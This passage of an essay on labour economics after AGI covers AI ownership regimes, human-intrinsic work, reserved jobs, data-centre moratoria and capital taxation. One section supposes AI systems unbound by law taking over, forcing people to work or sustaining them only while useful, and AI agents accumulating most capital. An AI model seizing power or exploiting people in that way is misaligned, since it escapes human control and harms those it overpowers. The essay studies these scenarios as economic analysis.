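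Kulveit also thinks economists make incompatible assumptions when they treat AI as capital that companies can replicate but still expect comparative advantage to keep people relevant. If an AI system can start a copy of itself, it can take on another job for only the price of running the copy. People could then have a comparative advantage and still earn one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which is less than a tenth of a cent an hour at the US federal minimum of $7.25. At such wages, as Newman argued against Smith, dealing with a person could cost more than the work is worth. But copies need hardware, so this argument holds only if hardware is cheap.

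### Why opportunity costs would still matter

Economists can reply that their basic concepts do not depend on today's institutions. For example, Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that economics studies decisions under scarcity, and that some things would remain scarce even if machines could produce most goods very cheaply. Restrepo shows that wages need not fall to zero when AI can do every task, because the compute needed to replace a person has other uses.

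The conquest of Portugal supports this defence, because a dictator with limited workers and vineyards still wastes less by comparing opportunity costs when deciding what each should produce. An AI system that controlled everything would face the same problem with energy and land. But opportunity costs only measure the value of using people's labour, or the land they live on, in one way or another. Who receives that value depends on a separate rule. The Portuguese get cloth for their wine under free trade, but they may get nothing under the dictator.

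Economists' conclusions about employment therefore depend on who owns AI systems and whether the law binds them:

| | Who receives what AI earns | Can people count on being paid? | Who might want a human worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own AI under law | Its human owners | Yes, but perhaps too little to live on | Human customers, or employers who find people cheaper |
| AI owns property under law | AI systems and any people who own capital | Yes, but perhaps too little to live on | The same, with AI systems among the employers |
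| No law binds AI | Whoever has the most power | No | Whoever has the most power |

### AI that people own under law

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways that courts could hold AI agents responsible for their contracts, one of which is to require companies to register each agent to a person or organisation legally accountable for everything it does. AI would then still be treated as a tool or an employee's software, and people would receive its earnings.

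Most of the results in the economic models apply when AI systems can be treated as workers. Employers then pay people no more than AI would cost for the same work. If wages can fall freely, anyone willing to accept the market wage can find a job. But Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that scarce land could push that wage below subsistence. People as a group can still become much richer, because AI's earnings go to human owners.

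Those owners might also hire people for work that they want a person to do. Tabarrok relied partly on this possibility in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, which Byrnes cites as an example of the debate. Byrnes thinks such jobs matter little because they only move money between people, and people would be fine without jobs if they had enough income from elsewhere. That may be true of people as a group, but for someone who owns nothing, a job serving an owner could be the only source of income.

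*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and makes those who already have power more secure. The laws that protect workers without property could therefore weaken, even if people still owned every AI system.

### AI that owns property under law

The other approach Hadfield and Koh describe is to make AI agents legal persons, as companies already are. An agent could then sue and be sued, and would need assets in its own name so that a court could seize them to pay damages. A company's assets ultimately benefit its shareholders, but an AI agent with no owner could save or spend its income for its own purposes.

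Even if AI agents start with a small share of capital, they could come to own much of it. Suppose they own 1% of all capital, which earns 10% a year. The agents reinvest everything, while people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 4% a year. After about 82 years, the agents own half of all capital. People's wealth has grown 25-fold by then, so they could still pay each other for services and live well, as long as the agents had not bid up the price of land and energy more than 25-fold. But people would no longer be certain to gain from owning the machines, and they might lose any political power that came with wealth.

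AI agents would also be employers, but they would have no obvious reason to prefer human workers. Jobs that depend on customers wanting a human would therefore rely on human spending, which would be a shrinking share of all spending.

Human wages would not necessarily rise if AI agents owned their own labour. One agent could refuse to work for less than $20 an hour, but if anyone could copy agents, some copy would probably accept slightly more than its running costs. The law would also have to limit copying to keep wages up.

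### AI that no law binds

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) presents a simple model of an economy without property rights. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the stronger can take anything from the weaker. For example, if three parties want land and there are ten acres, the strongest might be able to use six acres and the other two three each. The strongest then gets six acres, the next strongest gets three, and the weakest gets the remaining one.

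This outcome is efficient in the economists' sense, because nobody can have more unless somebody else has less. Piccione and Rubinstein show that market prices exist that would almost support such an outcome. Efficiency and prices therefore do not depend on justice or consent. The weakest party gets an acre only because the stronger parties can use a limited amount of land. If the strongest could use ten acres, the others would get nothing, and the outcome would still be efficient.

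Piccione and Rubinstein defend the assumption of limited consumption partly on the grounds that a person can physically consume only so much. The assumption is much less safe for AI systems, which could turn almost any amount of land and energy into more compute. However, in their basic model, using force takes no resources and weaker parties cannot form alliances. If people could ensure that AI systems would lose more than they gained from conquest, the systems might prefer to trade, as Europeans often did while Native nations were strong enough to resist.

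Byrnes considers an AI takeover the most likely result of AGI, which would make most of the discussion of wages irrelevant. With no law to bind them, AI systems might force people to work while people were still useful, or support them generously without asking for any work. If the systems cared only about output, they would keep people alive only while human labour was worth more than the resources needed to sustain it.

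## Work that people want done by people

As long as people own AI systems and the law protects property, some owners may hire other people because they want a person to do the job. The limits on pay in Smith's and Restrepo's arguments mostly depend on customers caring only about results. A robot that sings as well as a person may not hold down a singer's pay if the audience wants to hear a person.

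In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (March 2026), the economist Philip Trammell discussed what he calls human-intrinsic goods, which customers value partly because a person provides them. One test of whether a good or service is human-intrinsic is whether customers would pay less if they learned that a machine had replaced the person, even though they couldn't tell the difference in the work. If they would pay the same, people have the work only because they do it better or more cheaply than today's machines, and better machines could take it.

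### Concerts, taxis, therapists and judges

Trammell thinks human performers are part of what makes something a concert, even if robots can play just as well or reproduce human imperfections on request. Chess supports this view. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet by 2022 chess between humans was more popular than it had been for 50 years. But not all spending on music depends on a human performer. Someone who plays a recording while cooking may not care who or what made it.

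Most taxi passengers pay to get somewhere and don't need a person to drive them. Trammell writes that many people already prefer Waymo's driverless cars to an Uber with a driver, and that rich people with that preference would not take the Uber even if it were free. A reader objected that the taxi is too easy an example, because the human presence is the whole point of some services. In this reader's view, a tantra workshop led by a robot would not be a tantra workshop.

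Whether therapy is human-intrinsic can depend on the patient. The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes understanding someone's emotions, which AI increasingly does well, from also feeling them, which he thinks would require a conscious machine. A patient who wants to get over a fear of flying might be happy with an AI that understands the fear, while a widower might want to talk to someone who could also lose a wife.

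The test is harder to apply to a judge, because defendants neither choose nor pay for one. A defendant might well prefer whichever judge is more lenient. Other citizens may believe that a machine should never send a person to prison, even if its verdicts are very accurate. That is a moral belief rather than a consumer's taste, and it protects jobs mainly if the law enforces it.

### Why people want a person, and whether it will last

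Susskind gives several reasons for wanting a person to do a job. Visitors admire the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel partly because a man painted it. Sports fans enjoy seeing athletes push human limits, so a race between robots would be a poor substitute. Patients want empathy. Some people also have moral reasons, such as the view that only a human can be accountable for a life-or-death decision.

He doubts that all of these would survive if AI became much better. Few people want a human doctor regardless of the results, so patients might change their minds if AI diagnosis became far more reliable. Audiences might come to prefer music by AI because it drew on more human experience than any one composer has. Moral reasons are more durable if they don't depend on results. Once AI explains its decisions better than people do, someone who wanted human judges for their explanations should switch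 sides, but someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to pass sentence has no reason to.

Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, even in therapy. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument implies that a strong preference for human workers doesn't guarantee them high pay. Suppose a patient values an hour with a human therapist at $60 and an hour with an AI at $40, and the AI costs $3. The human can charge up to $23, which is the AI's $3 plus the extra $20 the patient will pay for a person. Now suppose another $5 of compute lets the AI remember every session and answer at any time of night, and the patient values these improvements at $20. The AI is now also worth $60 to the patient and costs $8, so the human can charge no more than $8, even though the patient likes human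 therapists as much as before.

This works only for customers who will accept a substitute for a person. Many football supporters would not, and no amount of compute can turn a robot into a human player. If football is supplementary work, this exception has little effect on growth, but it could have a large effect on pay.

### How a mild preference could dominate spending

Trammell shows that people could end up spending nearly all their money on human work without ever valuing it highly. He measures a person's satisfaction, *u*, with this formula:

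*u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)*

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person, *L* is the amount of human work per person, and *e* is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, no matter how much of either people have. Each additional unit of goods or work adds less satisfaction than the one before.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more small amount would add. For machine-made goods this is 10*e*⁻ᴷ, which shrinks quickly as they become plentiful. For human work it is *e*⁻ᴸ, which doesn't change if the amount of human work stays the same. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives total spending. With *L* fixed at 1, the results are:

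| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Value of a little more machine output, per unit | Value of a little more human work, per unit | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

At *K* = 10, people spend 99% of their money on human work, though it provides only about 6% of their satisfaction. They already have so many machine-made goods that they would give up many of them for one more concert. As machines become more productive in this example, labour's share first falls to a low of 9% at *K* = 1 and then recovers.

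Trammell argues that standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility. They usually combine everything into one kind of output, which people either consume or turn into new machines. Labour can then keep a high share of income only if making machines also requires people. In Trammell's model, machines can build more machines without people, and labour is a bottleneck only in producing what people consume.

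Human work is also a luxury in this example. If *K* is 5 and almost everyone has the same budget, an average person spends 52% of it on human work. Someone with less than 38% of the average budget spends nothing on human work, because they still get more value for their money from extra machine-made goods. Someone with ten times the average budget spends about 81% of it on human work. A wealthier society would therefore want more human work, but if most people were poor, few would buy it.

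### Other things to spend money on

Trammell doubts that labour's share will recover in this way. One reason is that other things besides human work could stay scarce and take a growing share of spending, such as natural beaches, historical objects, raw materials and clear flight paths for private jets. Neither these things nor human performances dominate the economy today. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Mining makes up 1.2%.

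Machine output could also stay valuable where people compete. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each use ten AI lawyers. If both add ten more, neither is closer to winning, and each would still pay to get ahead of the other. Trammell calls such services contest goods, and includes armies, cybersecurity and marketing among them. In his central case, doubling the supply of a contest good halves its price, so its share of spending stays the same however plentiful it becomes. That would keep labour's share below 100% without driving it to zero. But in a war where the larger force nearly always won, the share spent on machines could keep rising.

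Some wants may never be satisfied. People might always be willing to pay for longer lives, for example, and a philanthropist might want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. If one more unit of machine output is always worth at least 0.1, however much people already have, labour's share in the table drops from 99% to 27% at *K* = 10, and is less than 4% at *K* = 100. Labour's share could fall even if only some people had such wants. People who always want more capital save more, so they could end up owning most of it, and their spending would then largely determine labour's share.

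New inventions could have the same effect. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra money on singers. Singers still receive almost none of that money, because people invented cars and smartphones and spend it on those instead. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% now, although its maker could limit the supply to whatever was most profitable. Rivals invented other drinks, and a capable AI could invent alternatives to any human service that became expensive enough.

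Trammell accepts that human performers might be an exception. Even an enormous investment might not produce anything that people would rather watch than the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But most workers would gain little from a few stars being irreplaceable.

### The time it takes to enjoy human work

People also need time to enjoy human work, and they can't make more of it. Trammell illustrates this with a different formula:

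*u = (1 − L) · N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L*

*L* is now the fraction of their time that people spend on something human-intrinsic, such as a play, and *N* is the quality of what machines can offer. Time at the play is always worth 1, and the same time with machine-made entertainment is worth *N*(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ). Once the machine-made entertainment is worth more than 1, nobody goes to the play. If *N* is 2, for example, it is worth 0.79 at *K* = 0.5 and 1.26 at *K* = 1, so people stop going at some *K* between those values. If *N* is less than 1, people keep going however many machines there are.

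Price makes no difference here, because even a free play takes an evening. Trammell applies the same reasoning to appetite and space in the home. A meal cooked by a person replaces a machine-made one that may taste better, and a handmade chair takes up room that could go to a more comfortable machine-made one.

The switch is abrupt because the formula gives every hour at the theatre the same value. If people enjoyed their first play of the year much more than their twentieth, they would go less often but not stop. Some human work also takes up hardly any of the customer's time, such as nursing, since a hospital patient has to lie in bed whether the nurse is a person or a robot. People might also pay for a small human contribution to something machines mostly make, although Trammell doubts that a single hand-sewn stitch would make them value a machine-made sweater more.

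### Imas's relational sector

Alex Imas is more hopeful about jobs. In *What will be scarce?*, published in April 2026, he predicts that workers will move into what he calls the relational sector, where the human element is part of what customers pay for. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. He expects labour to remain a substantial part of the economy, but does not claim that its share will not fall. He also limits this forecast to rich countries, because poorer ones that depend on exporting standardised goods may not have the income to pay for the change.

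His historical evidence is that people spend their money differently as their incomes rise. Economists have estimated that more than 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services came from people wanting different things as they became richer, and about a quarter from changes in relative prices. Spending differs in a similar way between rich and poor households today. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

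Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats.

This evidence shows that people buy more services as they get richer, but not that they want a human to provide them. Parents who pay for a private tutor may want good exam results, and so far people have been the best tutors available. Customers at a coffee shop may be paying for comfortable seats and ceramic cups, which the shop could provide without a barista. To find out whether customers want a human or just the service, researchers would have to offer them a machine that did the job equally well, which was impossible for most of the period these statistics cover.

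In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected to using today's rich as a guide to everyone's future. He wrote that rich people have spent more on handmade things since the Dark Ages, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, even though society is now hundreds of times richer. A future middle-class family may be as rich as today's billionaires but spend its money on things nobody has invented yet.

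Imas replied that performers are the wrong group to look at, because education and care are already large sectors. He also thought today's rich are a better guide than the medieval rich, since they can choose from a huge variety of machine-made goods and still spend heavily on personal services. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share may have risen and could keep rising. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about how much of what people pay a doctor or a barista is for the human contact.

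When the two economists appeared together on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026, Imas suggested finding out by asking people what they would pay for a medical service provided entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a doctor delivered the diagnosis and offered support. He said that nobody has collected such data, and that his argument holds only if replacing the human would make the service less valuable in enough different jobs.

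### What people pay for human work

Studies of whether people prefer creative work by humans get results that depend heavily on whether participants have to pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than by AI. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson showed 654 participants a short story, told some that a human wrote it and others that AI did, and measured how much money and effort they would give to finish reading it. Participants rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, but they offered just as much money and effort to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

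In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games. In their first study, 296 people designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, then bid real money to play games by other participants and by an AI that came up with its own designs and passed them to the same coding agent. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. In a later study with new buyers, the AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers.

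Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no measurable difference to their offers. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They also offered no more when they knew that the money would go to the human designer. Buyers without labels could not tell the games apart. On average, they gave the AI's games a 59.3% chance of being human-made and the human designers' games 58.2%. The designers overestimated their own work. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected their games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more.

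These results weaken the case for a general human premium, but games are a hard test for it. Buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer. The human designs also relied on AI for the coding, so buyers could learn from the label only that a person had supplied the ideas. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far the findings apply to markets with stars, such as music, or to sellers whom customers know personally.

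Imas and Graelin Mandel found a human premium for physical art prints in an experiment where participants bid for prints that came either as a single copy or as one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated prints by 21%. Imas thinks people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, even when only one copy exists. Together, the experiments suggest that people will pay extra for a unique object made by a person, but perhaps not for a human idea in something anyone can copy.

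Such a premium is hard to charge if buyers can't tell human work from AI work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to identify which of 50 pictures were human-made. The typical participant got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths chose as their favourite an AI-made picture that they believed a human had made.

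A taste for human art could therefore benefit people who sell AI art without admitting it. Human artists would need a reliable way to prove that their work is their own, and Imas lists certifying where things come from among the jobs of the future. Proving this is less of a problem for nurses and waiters, as long as customers can see that they are human. But none of these experiments covers nursing, teaching or therapy, which account for many more jobs than games and pictures.

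### How many jobs, and at what pay

Imas reports that the more relational parts of the US economy employ nearly 50 million people, a little under a third of all workers. This is an upper estimate of how many workers are paid partly for being human, because it counts everyone in sectors like education and care. It includes hospital clerks who never meet patients, and cooks whose diners would be happy to have a better machine make their food.

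Imas expects AI to take over the impersonal tasks and leave people with the personal ones. This could still reduce employment. Suppose a doctor spends a quarter of the day with patients and the rest on paperwork. If AI does the paperwork, the doctor has four times as much time for patients, so the number of doctors stays the same only if patients want four times as much time with them. Patients might want longer appointments, but that may not be enough to fill the extra time.

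The imaginary island shows how much of its income people would have to spend on each other. After AI arrives, the 100 islanders live in an economy with a total income of $12 million, and each needs $10,000 a year to live. Suppose the only paid work left is work that customers want a person to do:

| Share of total income paid for human work | Total wages | Wage if all 100 earn the same | Wage of the other 95 if five stars earn half |
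|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $72,000 | $720 | about $380 |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $12,000 | about $6,300 |
| 25% | $3 million | $30,000 | about $15,800 |

The top row uses an upper bound on the share of US GDP that now goes to wages in arts, entertainment and recreation. At that share, only seven of the island's 100 people could earn a living wage. At 10%, everyone could live on their wages if pay were equal, but if five stars took half of the pay, the other 95 people could not.

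How evenly pay is spread among workers depends on how many customers each one can serve. A singer can reach millions through recordings, so listeners can all choose the same few favorites. A therapist can see only a limited number of patients each week, so a popular one can't serve the whole market. Demand for unique objects also spreads work among more people, because a potter can sell each pot only once. Jobs based on empathy or personal contact are therefore likely to employ many more people than jobs based on outstanding achievement.

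But competition for such jobs might keep their pay low. Many people can learn to be a good waiter or carer, and workers who lost other jobs would seek these ones. Imas mentions telephone operators, whom companies replaced with automatic exchanges between about 1920 and 1940. The operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay. AGI would push people out of many more occupations at once and leave them fewer kinds of jobs to move into.

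Demand for human work also depends on how the machines' owners spend their money. Patel pointed out that people who serve others for a living will spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, whose producers don't want human baristas. Suppose everyone spends 20% of their income on human work. If owners receive $10 million from machines, they pay $2 million to workers, who pay each other $400,000, and so on. Total wages come to only $2.5 million, and they would stop if the owners stopped buying human work.

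Very rich owners might not buy enough human work to keep everyone else employed. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, so that the company can keep investing. Today, such investment pays people to build data centres, but robots could eventually do that work. Owners would also have limited time to use people's services. On an island of 100 people where one person owned everything, paying the other 99 a living wage would take only about 8% of the island's income. But if the owner had to give each of them individual attention, each would get less than ten minutes a day. An owner who wanted an orchestra or a large household staff could employ many people without giving each of them individual attention.

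## Jobs and income protected by law, ownership or goodwill

Even if employers and customers would always choose a machine over them, people could still have jobs if the law required someone to employ them. They could also live without jobs if they owned enough property, or if whoever controlled the machines chose to support them. These protections depend on who makes the rules and who can enforce them, and little on how productive people are.

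### What a law can hold constant

A government could reserve a list of tasks for people, require a certain number of jobs, guarantee people a percentage of all work, or guarantee them a share of income. On the imaginary island, AI raises the total amount of work fivefold and total income to $12 million. Suppose both then grow another tenfold:

| What the law holds at its old level | When income is $12 million | When income is $120 million |
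|---|---|---|
| A list of tasks | People still do them | People still do them |
| 100 jobs at $30,000 | Wages take 25% of income | Wages take 2.5% of income |
| 50% of all work | Each person does 5 times as much as before | Each person does 50 times as much |
| 60% of income | $72,000 each | $720,000 each |

Only reserving a percentage of work for people becomes impossible. Nobody can do 50 times as much work as before, so the islanders could obey the law only by leaving most of their machines idle. Total work cannot exceed the amount people do divided by the percentage the law reserves for them. On Nottingham's figures, if 4 billion workers had to do 4% of all work, the world would be limited to 100 billion worker-equivalents, which is about today's total. Reaching a trillion would take 40 billion workers. A government could avoid the problem by weighting each task by what it pays, but the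 law would then in effect protect a share of income.

The other three kinds of protection can last however much the economy grows, but each has a limitation. If only people may judge trials but companies settle their disputes through AI arbitrators, the courts will need few judges. A fixed number of jobs becomes easier to afford as the economy grows, though some of the jobs may serve no purpose. People can receive a share of income without working, so this protection may not preserve jobs.

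### Work that laws and contracts already reserve

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its petrol stations still employ attendants to do what most American drivers do themselves. Laws like this can evidently preserve jobs for decades after the practical need for them has gone. Governments can also repeal these laws, as Oregon did with a similar ban in 2023.

Professional licences reserve far more work, and about a fifth of American workers hold one. In August 2025 Illinois extended this protection to cover AI by allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for chores such as scheduling, but anyone who offers therapy by AI risks a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The law protects therapists even from an AI that patients would prefer, but it doesn't guarantee them patients, since people can still discuss their problems with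 a general chatbot.

Other laws require a person to make a particular decision. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a doctor or another qualified professional makes the decision, although software may still approve care. Such rules may create very little work. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account.

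Regulators can also reduce the human work they require on a schedule. In a 2026 pilot in Utah that lets an AI prescribe medicine, physicians review less of its work at each stage. Suppose a physician approves every prescription at first but later checks only a weekly sample of 20. That sample would be 2% of the prescriptions if the AI wrote 1,000 a week, and 0.2% if it wrote 10,000. The rule would still require human review, but the amount of review would not grow with the number of patients.

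Union contracts often protect some jobs. The 2023 contract between Hollywood studios and the Writers Guild of America does not let AI count as a writer, and it requires studios to hire three to six writers for most series, depending on season length. It does not set how many series studios must make. The guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, partly because of its strike and partly because studios ordered fewer shows.

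Dockworkers have resisted new machines in some contracts and accepted them in exchange for money and job security in others. The contract for ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated equipment. On the West Coast, the union agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanise freely. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers and paid $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The deal protected existing workers' incomes but didn't help people who might have become dockworkers later.

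### Competition from places that reserve nothing

Critics of reserved jobs expect places that protect human work to lose business to places that don't. If one port bans automated cranes, shipping companies can use another. Owners of machines would also lobby against the rules, and voters might stop supporting the rules once they saw how much cheaper goods were elsewhere.

This objection is weak for local services. Drivers in New Jersey can't import an attendant's work, and a slightly higher petrol price has not ruined the state's economy. A contract that covers a whole coast also leaves shipping companies with fewer alternative ports. A government could tax imported goods made without the protected workers, though its own consumers would then pay more.

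The long-run effect of a rule also depends heavily on whether it makes an economy smaller or makes it grow more slowly. If reserving haircuts for people costs a country 2% of its income, the country will still be 2% poorer than its rivals in 50 years. But if it reserves jobs in the factories that build robots, and this lowers its growth from 20% a year to 15%, a rival that started out equal and kept growing at 20% would be more than twice as rich after 20 years and about eight times as rich after 50. That rival could become a military threat.

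Restrepo's distinction between supplementary and bottleneck work helps to identify which rules reserving work for people would reduce output most. In the bread-and-wine example, a law that let only people make wine would hold output at 100 meals an hour however much compute there was. The 100 workers would earn all 100 meals, compared with the 83 they would earn alongside AI. Without the law, an economy with 131,000 units of compute could make 11,000 meals, and a tax of less than 0.2% on that output would give workers the same 17 extra meals. Reserving bottleneck work therefore sacrifices far more output than is needed to raise workers' incomes, unless they cannot rely on anyone to pay the tax.

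### Limits on data centres

A government could leave every job open to AI and limit the amount of AI instead. When Smith reposted his essay on comparative advantage in 2026, he described it as a case for some limit on data centres, though perhaps not "the hard cap that Bernie Sanders is advocating". He mentioned taxing the owners of AI as an alternative.

A limit could help workers by leaving more land and energy for food and homes, and by keeping compute scarce, which would raise what people can charge for work that AI could do. Smith's human doctor can charge at most a fifth of the price of a unit of compute. If a limit kept that price at $1,000 when it would otherwise fall to $50, the doctor could charge up to $200 instead of $10.

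Under the limit, patients would pay $200 for a human appointment worth $200 to them, when they could otherwise have bought an AI appointment worth $1,000 for $50. Each patient would lose a benefit worth $950, while the doctor would gain $190. Anyone who already owned a data centre would also collect $1,000 for each unit instead of $50, so a ban on new data centres would enrich the companies that had built first. The government could recover some of that money by taxing existing data centres or auctioning permits.

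A limit on electricity would also restrict AI less over time. If the amount of AI work per kilowatt-hour doubled every two years, the same electricity supply would power 32 times as much AI work after a decade.

The most ambitious proposal is Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would stop companies from building or upgrading any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws to review AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and local communities could reject them.

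The bill does not define how much displacement is acceptable. If "prevent" means that nobody may lose a job to AI, Congress might never meet the condition, and the pause would become permanent. To deal with foreign competition, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. That would slow countries that depend on American chips but also encourage them to make their own.

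Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version of the data centre moratorium bill in June (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). When she and Sanders presented the plan in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber. It has since gained some support. In November, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national pause (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The House has already passed a milder bill by a large margin. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay for their own electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

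States have moved faster. In July 2026 New York became the first to impose a statewide pause on permits for large data centres. The governor's order suspends certain environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying their effects (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The governor expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts data centres that mainly serve purposes such as medical care and education. In December, a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). In Virginia, a state senator has proposed blocking permits for three years from July 2027 (Krishnan, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*,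 2026).

Many states used to compete for data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) finds that about 11% of the bills in the latest legislative sessions would create or increase incentives for building data centres, compared with 32% in an earlier review.

State limits on data centers may protect local residents from noise and higher bills, but they do little to protect jobs. An office in Buffalo can replace its bookkeeper with AI that runs in Texas. To keep compute scarce enough to raise wages, a limit would have to cover most of the places where companies could build. Such a limit would also eliminate some of the construction jobs that AI is creating now.

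### Living on property

Someone who needs $10,000 a year and earns nothing from work could live on $200,000 of capital with a 5% return. If automation raised returns to 20%, $50,000 would be enough. Many people have much less. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022.

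Owning a house gives some protection because the owner pays no rent, but it might not bring in much income. Among the poorer half of Americans, property makes up about half of all wealth. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation because they contribute nothing to making computers or robots. Most of a typical home's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that land might become worth far more if it were needed for robot factories and solar panels.

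Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, this process no longer limits inequality.

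Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn a 20% return each year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of its income. After 50 years the first family is about 77 times as rich as the second, though the second family's wealth has also grown more than a hundredfold. A family that spends its capital is at greater risk, because without wages it can't earn the money back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their savings.

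One proposal relies mainly on a progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. But investors can move their money to a country with lower taxes. If returns are 5% and they send all new investment there, that country will have twice as much of their capital as the higher-tax country after about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes a year. Robot factories could also be built almost anywhere, because they would not need to be near skilled workers.

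Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel argue that taxing it would not contain inequality, because only about 5% of the world's income goes to natural resources. A land tax could still prevent destitution if total income grows enough. The islanders need $1 million a year between them to live. Five per cent of a $12 million income is $600,000, but 5% of $120 million is $6 million, enough to support everyone unless the cost of living rises more than sixfold.

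Restrepo suggests two ways to share the income from compute. A government could leave compute in private hands and pay a universal income, presumably from taxes. Or it could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. A public stake gives people a claim on future growth without a new tax each year, but it also gives whoever runs the government control over a great deal of wealth.

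Norway and Alaska already do something similar with oil money. Norway's national fund is worth over $300,000 per person. If the government spends 3% of it a year, that is about $9,000 per person, which pays for public services but would not be enough to live on there. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

### What would make the owners pay

Alaska's annual dividend to its residents proved less secure than many had thought. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the payment depended on each year's budget. Alaskans could still vote, work and strike, whereas people whose labour nobody needed would have fewer ways to defend such a payment.

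In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can help or threaten those in power. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. That reason would disappear if almost all revenue came from AI. Parents' preference for human teachers would also be less likely to save teaching jobs. Parents might want human teachers as much as ever, but they would have less money to pay them, and the government would have less reason to do so.

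Drago and Laine compare the effect of AI to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have slow growth and widespread poverty. Governments of these countries can fund themselves without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it could also replace soldiers and officials, and wouldn't run out as oil does. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

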